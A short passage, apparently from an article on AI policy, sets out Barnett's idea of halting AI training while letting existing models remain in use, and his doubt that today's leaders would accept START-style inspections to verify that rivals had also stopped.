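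Barnett would address this dependence by letting people keep using existing models while training stops. That would have spared the Pentagon its seven months of replacing Claude, but Michael's complaint about falling behind the frontier would remain, so Barnett thinks a lasting halt would need proof that rivals had stopped too. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept the same for AI.
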